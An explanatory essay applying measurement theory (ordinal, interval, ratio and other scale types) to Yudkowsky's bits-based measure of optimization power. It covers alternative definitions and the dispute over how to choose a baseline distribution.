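# Scale types for measures of optimization power

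## What does it mean for a measurement to have a scale type?

Optimization power is a proposed measure of how strongly a system pushes the world toward the outcomes it prefers. The system can be a person, a chess program or natural selection. Each produces results that would almost never occur by chance alone, and the proposal is to measure optimization power by how improbable those results are. Later proposals usually start from the version in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which is measured in bits.

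Whether a system that scores 20 bits optimizes twice as hard as one that scores 10 depends on the measure's *scale type*. Measurement theory, a branch of applied mathematics that developed mostly in psychology and economics, classifies measures by which comparisons between their values are meaningful. A 20-kilogram stone is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram stone, but a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. On the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which of them scratches which, even the sizes of the gaps between the numbers carry no information.

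### Outcomes, rankings, utilities and bits

An *outcome* is a state of the world that a system may bring about. A *preference ordering*, or ranking, lists outcomes from worst to best, possibly with ties. It doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. For example, if someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, we can't tell whether the difference between water and coffee is larger for them than the difference between coffee and tea.

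A *utility function*, unlike a ranking, contains distances between outcomes. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. If someone finds coffee for certain exactly as good as a coin toss between tea and water, then the utility of coffee lies halfway between the utilities of tea and water. The zero and the unit are arbitrary. According to Yudkowsky, a ranking is enough to say how improbably good a final outcome was, while a utility function also lets us ask how improbably high the expected utility of a *plan* was.

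The *baseline distribution* gives the probability that each outcome would have had if the system had not optimized. A *bit* is one halving of a probability, so a probability of 1/2 corresponds to one bit, 1/4 to two bits and 1/1,024 to ten. Yudkowsky's measure takes the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the system reached and expresses it in bits. If that probability is one in a million, the result is 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post on the same measure, uses this figure as its example.

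Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the baseline gives each position an even chance, a system that forces the switch into the good position scores one bit. Now suppose one system sets ten such switches correctly and another sets twenty, where only a full set counts as success. They score 10 and 20 bits. The second result involves twice as many switches but is 1,024 times as improbable, since chance would produce it once in 1,048,576 tries instead of once in 1,024. Yudkowsky took the logarithm because the improbabilities grow so fast. That is a sensible reason, but it does not settle whether twice the bits or twice the improbability should count as "twice as hard".

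The name of a unit does not determine a measurement's scale type. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several proposals, points out that information has one consistent scale, the bit, across very different contexts, and asks whether the same could hold for optimization. That question is still open, and calling a unit of optimization a "bit" does not answer it.

### Representation and uniqueness

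Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, set out the approach that most of the field has followed. We start with an *empirical structure*, which is a set of things and the observable relations among them. We then assign numbers to the things so that familiar relations among the numbers match the observed ones. A *representation theorem* states conditions under which such an assignment exists. A *uniqueness theorem* states how any two such assignments are related, which determines the scale type.

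*Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) works through the simplest case, a ranking. A person ranks some items without ties. We give the first item any positive number, say 1. We give the second item 1.5 if the person prefers it to the first, and 0.5 if not. When a new item falls between two earlier ones, we give it their average, and so on. The numbers then have the same order as the preferences, but so do any numbers we get by applying an increasing function to them. If 1, 3, 5 and 7 represent the ranking, then −5, 5, 289 and 993 represent it equally well.

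Length has more structure than an ordering. Placing two rods side by side shows which is longer, and placing them end to end makes a third rod, an operation that measurement theorists call *concatenation*. We can therefore require numbers that respect the order and also add, so that the number for the joined rod is the sum of the numbers for its parts. To measure a rod, we choose a unit and count how many copies fit, say more than 7 and fewer than 8. Counting again with a rod half as long as the unit halves the uncertainty, and repeated halving converges on a single number.

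The procedure works only if the rods meet certain conditions. "Longer than" must be transitive, joining equal rods to two others must not reverse their order, the grouping of three rods in a row must not matter, and enough copies of even a very short rod must exceed the length of any long one. Narens and Luce (1986) recount in *Measurement* that Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and Otto Hölder in 1901 proved from such assumptions that an additive assignment exists and that any two such assignments differ by a constant factor. Choosing a unit therefore fixes the number for every length. On an ordinary thermometer, equal expansions of the liquid mark equal steps of temperature, but both the zero and the size of a degree must still be chosen.

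Representing the joining of rods by addition was a choice. We could instead give each rod the number 2 raised to the power of its length. The order would still be right, but joining two rods would correspond to multiplying their numbers, and a change of unit would raise all the numbers to a common power instead of multiplying them by a constant. A rod twice as long as another would have the square of the other's number, even though the rods themselves had not changed. Suppes and Zinnes therefore attach the scale type to the empirical structure, the numerical structure and the assignment together, and hold that the numbers alone do not have one. This matters for bits because the same choice arises with the switches. Twenty switches are twice as many as 10, but their 1,048,576 possible settings are the square of the 1,024 settings of 10 switches.

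Physicists make such choices too. Narens and Luce give the example of velocities, which combine when one moving body carries another. Even in relativity theory, one can assign numbers to velocities so that they add when combined, but this gives light an infinite velocity and breaks the rule that velocity is distance divided by time. Physicists keep the rule and accept a more complicated formula for combining velocities.

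### The scale types

The psychologist S. S. Stevens popularized the names ordinal, interval and ratio. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to their numbers preserve what the scale represents. These changes are now called *permissible transformations*. The table adds two types to Stevens's three. In it, *r* and *s* are arbitrary constants, with *r* always positive and *s* positive on the log-interval scale.

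| Scale | Permissible transformations | A comparison that survives them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | *a* exceeds *b* | Mohs hardness |
| Interval | *x* → *rx* + *s* | the gap between *a* and *b* is twice the gap between *c* and *d* | Celsius temperature, calendar dates, utility |
| Log-interval | *x* → *sx*^*r* | the ratio *a*/*b* is the square of the ratio *c*/*d* | density, on one way of measuring it |
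| Ratio | *x* → *rx* | *a* is twice *b* | length, mass |
| Absolute | only *x* → *x* | *a* is 7 | the number of people in a room |

Suppes and Zinnes also list a *difference scale*, on which one may add a constant but not change the unit. Taking logarithms turns a ratio scale into a difference scale, and a log-interval scale into an interval scale.

### Meaningful statements

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement *meaningful* if and only if every permissible transformation of its numbers leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. They apply this definition to two statements about the weather.

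Whether the statement "the ratio of today's maximum temperature to yesterday's is 1.10" is true depends on the units. If the readings are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, the ratio is 1.10 and the statement is true. In Celsius the same readings are 43.3 and 37.8, the ratio is about 1.15, and the statement is false. Adding "in Fahrenheit" to the statement gives it a definite truth value, but it then describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units.

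The ratio of two temperature differences is the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Suppose the maximum temperatures for yesterday, today and tomorrow are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit. The differences are 19 and 20, and their ratio is 0.95. In Celsius the readings are 15.56, 26.11 and 37.22, the differences are 10.55 and 11.11, and the ratio is again 0.95. Subtraction cancels the arbitrary zero, and division cancels the arbitrary unit.

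So the fact that twenty is twice ten doesn't establish that a system scoring twenty bits has twice the optimization power of one scoring ten. Adding "in bits" to the claim doesn't settle it, just as adding "in Fahrenheit" didn't settle the claim about temperature. We would need a reason to use bits rather than some other increasing function of the same improbability.

Under this definition, whether a statement is meaningful depends on the whole statement, not on whether it contains a sum. On an interval scale, the claim that two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's is meaningless, but the claim that January was warmer on average than February is meaningful, even though an average contains a sum. On an ordinal scale, even comparing averages is meaningless. Suppose one system scores 1 and 5 on two tasks and another scores 2 and 3, so their averages are 3 and 2.5. An increasing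 function that leaves 1, 2 and 3 unchanged and moves 5 to 3.5 lowers the first system's average to 2.25, which is below the second's.

Stevens concluded that means and standard deviations are, strictly, out of place on ordinal data, but he conceded that this "illegal" practice often leads to fruitful results. Many statisticians never accepted the prohibition. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that those who apply the typology ignore both the early criticisms of it and decades of later work in data analysis. Their objection concerns which methods an analyst may use on a set of data. It does not refute the narrower point that a conclusion which changes with an arbitrary choice of numbers is partly about that choice. Suppes and Zinnes, however, allow that invariance may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness, and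 Narens and Luce thought it unclear when invariance is an adequate test.

### Why there are so few scale types

Science uses only a handful of scale types, which is odd because endless families of transformations could each define one. Stevens described the types he found but did not argue that there could be no others. That argument came in the 1980s and relies on the symmetries of the empirical structure. A *symmetry*, or automorphism, rearranges the elements while preserving every relation among them. For example, stretching every length by the same factor is a symmetry because longer rods stay longer and joined rods still match the sum of their parts.

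Narens (1981), in *On the Scales of Measurement*, classified structures by two properties of their symmetries, homogeneity and uniqueness. A structure is *homogeneous* if for any two elements some symmetry carries one to the other, so no element has properties that distinguish it from the others. The stronger condition of *n*-point homogeneity requires that for any two sets of *n* elements, some symmetry carries one to the other in the same order. A structure is *n*-point unique if any two symmetries that agree at *n* different elements agree everywhere, and *finitely unique* if this holds for some finite *n*.

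For length, both numbers are 1. Any length can be carried to any other by some stretch, and knowing where a stretch sends one length tells you where it sends them all. For Celsius-type temperature, both numbers are 2, since two fixed temperatures, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, determine a conversion. For a bare ranking of a continuum, neither number is finite, because even after you fix where a thousand elements go, the elements between them can still move.

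The classification theorem concerns structures on a continuum, whose elements are ordered like the real numbers. Luce and Narens (1987), in *Measurement Scales on the Continuum*, state that if such a structure is homogeneous and finitely unique, its scale is ratio, interval, or one type in between. Narens had dealt with the cases in which the degrees of homogeneity and uniqueness are equal, showing that they cannot both be a finite number greater than 2. T. M. Alper then settled the remaining cases, using an unpublished result of Andrew Gleason. The in-between type permits the transformations *x* → *kⁿx* + *s*, where *k* is a fixed number and *n* is any integer. An example is a thermometer whose zero anyone can move but whose degree can be rescaled only by powers of ten.

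Fixed points are part of the reason. If two symmetries agree at some element, then performing one and undoing the other leaves that element where it was. One-point uniqueness therefore means that no symmetry except the identity fixes any element, and two-point uniqueness means that none except the identity fixes more than one. João Carnevale summarizes earlier results on such groups of transformations of the line. If no transformation except the identity has a fixed point, the only examples are essentially the shifts *x* → *x* + *s*. If each has at most one, they are essentially the interval-scale maps *x* → *rx* + *s*. Shifts need no separate entry because they are what ratio-scale maps become after taking logarithms. Log-interval scales don't need one either, because logarithms turn them into interval scales.

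This theorem helps less with optimization power than one would like, because its conditions are demanding. Luce and Narens note that a zero element or an upper bound rules out homogeneity, and their standard example is probability. The sure event is at least as likely as every other event, and no other kind of event has that property, so no symmetry can move it. Optimization bits come from probabilities, a ranking of outcomes may have a best member, and a finite list of outcomes is not a continuum. The theorem therefore does not show that optimization power must have a ratio or interval scale. Narens calls a structure absolute if its only symmetry is the one that leaves every element in place. When he wrote, hardly anyone had studied what such structures imply for measurement.

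### Campbell against Stevens

Much of this theory grew out of a dispute over whether anyone can measure a sensation. The physicist and philosopher Norman Campbell held that measurement from first principles needs a physical operation that behaves like addition. Lengths and weights have such an operation, but Campbell wrote in 1920 that temperature does not and can therefore be measured only through other quantities. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee that included Campbell to decide whether psychologists could estimate sensations quantitatively.

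For its final report of 1940, the committee used the sone scale of loudness as its test case. Stevens and a colleague had built the scale by asking listeners to judge the loudness ratios of pairs of tones. The committee's 19 members did not agree. One called any numerical law of sensation meaningless until someone could say what adding sensations means. Another, J. Guild, wrote that calling such procedures measurement "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse".

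Stevens replied that the committee had mistaken one good way of measuring for the only one. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things by rule, and said the kind of measurement depends on which transformations leave the scale's functions intact. He even claimed that someone with three suitably built balances could make a set of standard weights without ever putting two weights in the same pan, though he did not explain how.

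At the time he had few real examples to offer, and others appeared or became known only later. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived an interval scale of utility from choices between gambles. In the 1960s conjoint measurement, which works from trade-offs between two factors, gave interval scales without joining objects. Ratio scales took longer. Narens cites an operation that combines *x* and *y* into *x* + *y* + *x*^(1/3)*y*^(2/3). This operation is not equivalent to addition, because grouping matters. Combining three ones gives about 5.44 if you start from the left and about 6.08 if you start from the right. Yet multiplying every number by the same constant leaves the rule intact, so the unit is free and the scale is a ratio scale. If the rule is instead *x* + *y* + *x*²*y*², two ones make 3 and two twos make 20, but a change of unit would require 6. No rescaling preserves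 this rule, so the scale is absolute. Campbell was therefore wrong about the role of combining things, and having a way to combine them does not settle the scale type.

The handbook chapter *Representational measurement theory* similarly concludes that the classical models suited psychology badly, as the critics said, but that the critics were wrong to rule out any sound psychological measurement. It also disagrees with Stevens about his own test case, the sone scale, which he called a ratio scale because listeners had judged ratios. Narens and Luce answer that scale type is a theoretical notion that can be stated precisely only for an explicit axiomatic model of the empirical process, and that intuition is not enough to establish that a procedure yields a ratio scale. The listeners' answers may not behave like ratios even though they were told to judge ratios. By the same reasoning, the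 fact that a formula's outputs are in bits does not guarantee that they behave like lengths.

Density can have three different scale types, depending on the model. Suppes and Zinnes point out that if the measurements of mass and volume are fixed, dividing one by the other leaves no freedom, so density is on an absolute scale. If the units of mass and volume can change, density is on a ratio scale. Narens and Luce start with only the order by mass of different volumes of different substances. From that order alone, density is on a log-interval scale, and physicists get the familiar ratio scale by choosing an exponent of 1.

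We compute optimization power from a baseline distribution and a ranking. Once both are fixed, the formula gives a single number, just as one mass and one volume give one density. Whether 20 bits is "twice" 10 depends on which of the inputs could be changed while still describing the system correctly, and on whether anything that systems do corresponds to adding their bits.

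## How has optimization power been defined as a number?

Yudkowsky's calculation uses the system's ranking of outcomes and a measure, which gives the size of any set of outcomes. If there are finitely many possibilities, *Measuring Optimization Power* allows the measure to be a plain count. You gather every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one the system reached, then divide the size of that set by the size of the whole space. The resulting fraction is the relative size of the target that the system hit, and it is often extremely small. For example, a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would not come close to a play as good as Shakespeare's. The last step converts the fraction into bits.

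Written out, with *p*(*y*) for the share or baseline probability of outcome *y*, the *ranking measure* of an outcome *x* is

OP(*x*) = log₂(1/*P*(*x*)), where *P*(*x*) is the sum of *p*(*y*) over all outcomes *y* at least as good as *x*.

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, illustrates this with eight equally likely outcomes, X0 to X7, where the system prefers higher numbers. If it reaches X6, two of the eight outcomes are at least as good, which is a quarter of the space, so it scores 2 bits. X4 has four outcomes at least as good and scores 1 bit. X7 scores 3 bits, X5 scores 1.42, and X3, X2, X1 and X0 score 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0. The steps get larger toward the top, from 0.19 bits between X0 and X1 to a whole bit between X6 and X7. The size of a step doesn't depend on how strongly the system prefers one outcome to the next. Armstrong gives the outcomes evenly spaced utilities from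 0 to 7, and replacing the 7 with ten trillion would not change any score.

The measure also works when outcomes tie. Suppose a system flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible, no matter which coins show them. Three heads is one result in eight and scores 3 bits, but two heads scores only 1 bit, because half of the eight results have at least two heads. With infinitely many outcomes, the sum becomes an integral. Suppose the outcomes are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Landing on exactly 0.75 has probability zero, but the score depends on the probability of landing on 0.75 or above, which is 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. Only the best outcome, 1, would score infinitely many bits.

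### A count or a probability

Yudkowsky begins by counting possibilities, but a few paragraphs later describes the measure as giving "the unoptimized probabilities". The two readings agree when all outcomes would be equally likely without the system, as in the eight-state example, but usually they wouldn't be. Suppose a robot tidies a room, and the only possible outcomes are "tidy" and "untidy". Counting possibilities gives the robot a score of 1 bit, because it hits one outcome out of two. But if the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, using probabilities gives a score of 11 bits.

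Counting also makes the score depend on possibilities that nobody would have taken seriously. Suppose an agent must print a whole number, prefers smaller ones, and prints 0. If the printer handles ten digits, there are ten billion possible numbers and the agent scores 33.2 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores 66.4 bits, though printing 0 is just as easy. On the probability reading, the longer printer raises the score only if longer numbers would actually have been printed without the agent.

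The probability reading does require someone to say what would have happened without the system, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

### Bits as surprise

In information theory, the *surprisal* of an event is the logarithm of the reciprocal of its probability, and Yudkowsky intended his score to have this connection. The score measures how surprised you would be by a result this good if you believed that nothing was optimizing. A very surprising result is a reason to doubt that belief, so a high score can be evidence of an optimizer.

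Measuring optimization in bits works only if the ranking of outcomes comes from somewhere other than the result. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has about one chance in a billion, yet if the ranking puts the string that came up above all others, the formula gives 30 bits of optimization. Alex Altair calls this a paradox in *Draft: Detecting optimization*. The formula accepts any ranking, so any history seems to show strong optimization toward whatever state it ended in.

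Yudkowsky's answer is to count the bits needed to describe the goal. If you suppose that a mind is at work, stating what it wants and how powerful it is should shorten your total description of what happens. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 30 coin flips as the goal takes 30 bits, which is all that the supposition could have saved. Thirty heads in a row are different because "all heads" is a short description. Even then, Yudkowsky adds, you don't need to say that the coin *wants* to land heads if you can just say that it always does. Describing a system by its goals is useful when you can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take to get there.

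One commenter objected that the appeal to evidence repeats a well-known mistake about p-values. To weigh evidence for an optimizer, you need the probability of the actual result both with and without an optimizer. The ranking measure gives only the probability of a result at least as good without one. If you know that any optimizer would have scored at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits rules an optimizer out, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right, so bits are evidence only when combined with some expectation about what optimizers achieve. The score still describes how far up the ranking a result lies.

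### When the result is uncertain

A chess program wins some games and loses others, so a single game is a poor guide to its optimization power. The natural extension is to average the bits over the possible outcomes, weighting each by the probability that the system brings it about. If a system has an even chance of reaching X7, worth 3 bits, or X4, worth 1 bit, it scores 2 bits.

This moves the zero to an odd place, since only a system that reliably brings about the worst outcome scores zero. A system that changes nothing leaves the baseline distribution as it was, so its expected score in the eight-state example is the average of the eight scores, 1.09 bits. Where outcomes form a continuum without ties, doing nothing scores 1.44 bits whatever the baseline. If one instead subtracts the score of an earlier state from that of a later one, staying in the same state scores zero and moving down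 the ranking scores less than zero.

Armstrong's deeper objection is that no such average can reflect utilities. An even chance of X7 or X4 has the same expected score as X6 for certain, 2 bits. If the utility of X7 is ten trillion and the other utilities stay the same, the gamble is far better, because it is worth about five trillion and X6 is worth 6. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, X6 for certain is far better than the gamble. The order of the outcomes and their scores are the same in both cases, so any rule that values a gamble from those scores alone must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one.

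He also tried treating every gamble over X0 to X7 as an outcome, with all gambles equally likely. Getting X7 for certain is then a single point that is better than every other gamble, so it scores infinitely many bits. If we still score a gamble by averaging the scores of its possible results, a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of reaching X7 and otherwise ending in X0 also scores infinitely many bits, although nearly every other gamble is better.

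The reply is that a ranking contains no distances between outcomes, so comparing X6 with the gamble requires a utility function that the ranking doesn't supply. This holds for the bits of a single outcome, but not for the expected number of bits, because averaging already introduces distances between outcomes.

In the eight-state example, the gamble between X7 and X4 ties with X6 when outcomes are scored in bits. If we skip the logarithm and score each outcome by its improbability, X4, X6 and X7 score 2, 4 and 8, so the gamble averages 5 and beats X6. If we instead score each outcome by the share of the baseline that ranks below it, the three score 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the gamble averages about 0.69 and loses. All three scores put single outcomes in the same order. Comparing unreliable systems by their expected bits therefore relies on the logarithm.

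A ranking of states alone offers few ways to define a number. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 post, considers the related problem of summarizing a system's performance over time. Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on from the bottom of the ranking would allow averages, but the post calls this an unjustified hack. The remaining option is to pick a quantile, such as the median state, but the ranking doesn't determine which quantile to use either.

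### Optimization and agency

Altair accepts this limitation for optimization, but not for agents. He defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering, which requires no utilities. A ball rolling into a valley optimizes in this sense, and so does natural selection. An agent, however, has to choose among actions whose results it can't be sure of. Suppose the states run from A, the worst, to E, the best, and one action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, while another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. To choose between them on their merits, the agent needs to know how much better E is than D, and how much worse A is than B. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction reduces their error, involves no such choice.

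One person has questioned how clear this distinction is, suggesting that if a ball ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, those frequencies could perhaps serve as weights on the states, much like utilities. The same person noted that inferring a system's goal from what it typically does, and then measuring how well it achieves that goal, is close to circular.

Altair's case is convincing about whether a system optimizes, but it settles less about how much. *Order-theoretic optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, concedes that an ordering can show that a trajectory is going up, but that comparing the strength of two trajectories typically also takes a probability measure or a utility function. The ranking measure uses the baseline distribution, which describes what would have happened anyway, as its probability measure. Preferences contribute only the order, and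 the baseline distribution determines the sizes of the gaps between scores.

### Four things with one name

People who agree on the formula may still use it to measure different quantities, either the improbability of one result or the expected improbability of a system's results. If a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, a win scores 19.9 bits, but the expected score of holding the ticket is about 0.00002 bits, a million times less. The luckier the result, the less one can infer about the system from its score.

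Neither measures general ability. The ranking measure covers everything a system has at its disposal in its actual situation, so an idiot king, who gets more of what he wants, scores higher than a brilliant peasant. Replies to *How to measure optimisation power* mention a suggestion to measure instead the capacity to achieve narrow goals across a standard set of environments. Another reply shows why a single task can mislead. Subtraction is trivial, and finding values that make a complicated logical formula true may be intractable, yet the two problems can easily be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either. A pocket calculator and a machine that could solve any such formula would then get equal scores.

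*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives a more recent measure in the general sense. It defines a person's power by how well they could attain each of their possible goals. Its formula includes a base-2 logarithm so that the result is in bits, but these bits differ from those of the ranking measure because the formula doesn't need a single actual goal to rank the outcomes.

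People also use "optimization power" for the effort or computation that goes into a search. The 2014 post *What is optimization power, formally?* looked for a definition in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It found only an account in terms of the rate of improvement and "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement, and judged that account empty. The post also observes that informal discussion is mostly about speed and computing capacity. Armstrong replied that the concept is a good informal one if it isn't taken too literally.

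An outcome can be very improbable and still take little effort to produce. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Toby Ord compares two tasks that each require a string of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only all zeros or all ones will do, and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though the song is much harder to produce and a few lines of code solve the first task. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because we see the short program at once, and that it would be harder than the song for someone who guesses at random and learns only whether each guess succeeded. His answer is a fair defence of bits as a measure of improbability, but it also implies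 that they don't measure difficulty for any particular searcher.

Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, though he backs away from this calculation in the same post. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, yet the second mind may well be better designed. He writes that he "might have to be content with a partial ordering among intelligences", in which some pairs can't be ranked. One mind would rank above another if it did better with the same resources, but the ranking wouldn't show how much better.

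Dovetail's *Optimization* reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, as physicists use "power" for energy per unit of time. By this definition, a system that achieves 20 bits in two hours has the same power as one that achieves 10 bits in one hour.

### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) combines effort and improbability in a single number to measure biological intelligence. It compares the effort an organism is expected to need to reach a goal with the effort blind search would be expected to need. *Search efficiency*, *K*, is the base-10 logarithm of the blind-search effort divided by the organism's effort, so *K* = 3 means that blind search would need a thousand times as much. One unit of *K* is about 3.32 bits. In the paper's models of amoebas following a chemical signal and flatworms regrowing their heads,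 the advantage over blind search ranges from about 200-fold (*K* ≈ 2.3) to a sextillion-fold (*K* ≈ 21).

*K* is easy to relate to Yudkowsky's measure if blind search means drawing outcomes from the baseline one at a time, with equal effort per draw. Matching a result that has one chance in a million then takes a million draws on average. An agent that gets there in one step has a *K* of 6, which is equivalent to 19.9 bits, while an agent that needs a thousand steps has a *K* of 3. Chis-Ciure and Levin use a random walk through the permitted moves instead of independent draws, so their figures won't match Yudkowsky's measure exactly. They warn that *K* depends on the quality of the blind search model, since handicapping the random walker makes the organism look cleverer.

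*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) treats optimization power as an input, a number *k*, rather than calculating it from a result. It defines an optimizer as a rule that takes *k*, a value function and a starting distribution, and returns a new distribution. When *k* is zero, the distribution doesn't change. As *k* rises, the expected value never falls, and as *k* grows without limit, probability concentrates on the best available outcomes and the expected value approaches the highest available. The paper's main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(*k* × value) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

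In the eight-state example with values 0 to 7, the Boltzmann optimizer raises the chance of X7 from 12.5% at *k* = 0 to 63% at *k* = 1 and 86% at *k* = 2. The expected number of bits rises from 1.09 to 2.52 to 2.85, so doubling *k* does not come close to doubling the bits. Relabelling every *k* as *k*² would give another optimizer that meets all the conditions of the general definition. Those conditions therefore give *k* a fixed zero and an order, but they don't make it meaningful to say that one *k* is twice another. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar parameter, which it calls optimization pressure. Lowering it keeps a system's behaviour closer to a baseline distribution over policies.

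Developers and evaluators of AI mostly use tests instead of these definitions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Jack Clark uses to show overall AI progress, combines more than 40 benchmarks into one score per model. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, distinguishes the score a model reaches at a given expenditure from the expenditure it needs to reach a given score. The required expenditure is finite only if the model can reach that score. None of these measures requires a baseline distribution over outcomes, but all of them depend on the choice of tasks and the scoring rules.

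The table groups the measures by the inputs they require. The selection-based row includes best-of-*N* selection, which measures a system by how many random draws it would take for the best one to do as well as the system.

| Family | Ranking or utilities | Baseline | Other ingredients | Number it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking-based (Yudkowsky) | ranking | probabilities or a count of outcomes | the outcome reached, or the system's probabilities of reaching each | bits, or expected bits |
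| Selection-based (best-of-*N*; Chis-Ciure and Levin) | ranking, or a set of goal states | a distribution to draw from, or a model of blind search | for search efficiency, the cost of each step | number of draws, or the logarithm of a cost ratio |
| Utility-based (Cross and colleagues) | utility function | starting distribution | a rule for how probabilities shift toward better outcomes | the parameter *k* |
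| Test-based (Epoch Capabilities Index; METR) | scoring rule for each task | none over outcomes | a set of tasks and a budget | a score, or the cost of reaching one |

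## What can be compared if the baseline is left open?

People who agree on the formula for the ranking measure can still disagree about the baseline, but some comparisons between systems do not depend on which baseline they choose.

### Why people disagree about the baseline

As the printer example showed, counting all possible outcomes equally rewards an agent for avoiding ones that were never likely. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an extreme case. If we list one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways, anything that leaves physics alone looks like a superb optimizer. The commenter concludes that the measure has to take into account what would have happened anyway.

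That sounds reasonable but is hard to do. Another commenter there points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Suppose the chance of ending up with a taco by default is one in two in Berkeley and one in a thousand in the desert. Getting a taco then scores 1 bit in Berkeley and about 10 in the desert, which seems right. But the commenter thinks that finding those two probabilities is the entire problem. To know them, you must already know how hard tacos are to get, which is close to what you wanted to measure.

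Other commenters worry that the score depends on the observer's knowledge. If you understood a robot completely, you would know in advance that it was going to tidy the room, so its success would not surprise you. The reply is that the baseline is the probability that the room would end up tidy without the robot, so learning more about the robot doesn't change it. Becoming more certain that the room would have stayed untidy raises the robot's score. Anyone who objects to counterfactuals can instead set up the same messy room twice, add the robot only once, and compare the results.

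The experimenter still has to choose a baseline. If the two rooms are identical and nothing random happens, the room without the robot ends up untidy every time, and the robot scores infinitely many bits. To get a finite score, the experimenter has to vary something between runs, such as who walks past or whether a cleaner is due. The baseline then depends on which things vary and by how much.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, doubts that anyone can state a general rule for building a baseline. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive, though you can't predict any single turn. In the natural baseline, the friend turns at random at each junction. You don't believe random turns would lead to the airport, but you expect to arrive whichever way the friend turns, because you think the friend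 knows the way. To get the baseline, you have to forget the friend's skill while keeping what you know about the city.

One reply to Demski is that people easily imagine what a typical person would have done when they admire a competent friend. Demski accepts that they often can, but doubts that a satisfying mathematical version exists. He suspects that an exact procedure would have to detect agents, so that it could draw a line around the friend and delete the right beliefs. The measure could then be used to check a suspected agent, but not to find agents in the first place.

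Armstrong noticed a related difficulty. A complete description of an outcome includes whether the system exists, so "the room is tidy and there is a robot in it" and "the room is tidy and there is no robot" are different outcomes. To ask how likely the robot's result was without the robot, we must first decide to treat these two as the same.

### Proposed fixes and their costs

The simplest proposal is to use what would happen if the system did nothing as the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the baseline to be our beliefs about the outcome if we don't act, or if we take some default action, and adds that it could even be our beliefs before we act. These baselines can give very different scores. For a driver on a motorway, doing nothing might mean letting go of the wheel, and staying on the road for an hour would then score many bits. If the default action is to follow the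 car in front, staying on the road scores almost none.

A *reference agent* is a standard agent that we put in the system's place, using the distribution of outcomes it produces as the baseline. We then don't have to decide what counts as doing nothing. Suppose a chess program beats a certain opponent. The win scores 19.9 bits if the reference agent moves at random and would win one game in a million, but only 1 bit if the reference agent is a strong player who wins half the time. Both scores are reasonable descriptions of the same game. Mateusz Bagiński, who examined ranking-based optimization in 2024, adds that a reference agent gives a different distribution at each moment, so we must also choose which moment to use.

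Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* compares a system with itself under other starting conditions. If a system climbs 5 bits up the ranking in an hour, but averages 3 bits over a set of starting conditions, its *counterfactual optimization* is 2 bits. Subtracting the average stops a system from scoring well just because everything nearby drifts upward by default. But someone has to choose the set of starting conditions, which could be all possible ones or a sample, and calculating the bits already requires a probability distribution over states. Altair hopes the measure will clarify cases like bottle caps, which keep water in bottles without seeming to optimize anything. A commenter replies that bottle caps are disqualified because they stop working when their surroundings change, which is a matter of robustness rather than averages.

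To address the worry about the observer's knowledge, one commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same water as a liquid, whoever is looking. A baseline could therefore give each outcome a probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. That would nearly solve the printer problem, since a very short program prints 0 no matter how many digits the printer can handle.

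Using Kolmogorov complexity has considerable drawbacks. No algorithm can calculate it in general, and switching to another programming language can change it by up to a fixed number of bits, so small differences in score mean little. A taco's description is also the same length in the desert as in Berkeley, even though a taco is harder to get in the desert. To fix this, we could measure complexity relative to the surroundings, but then we again have to decide which facts about the surroundings to include.

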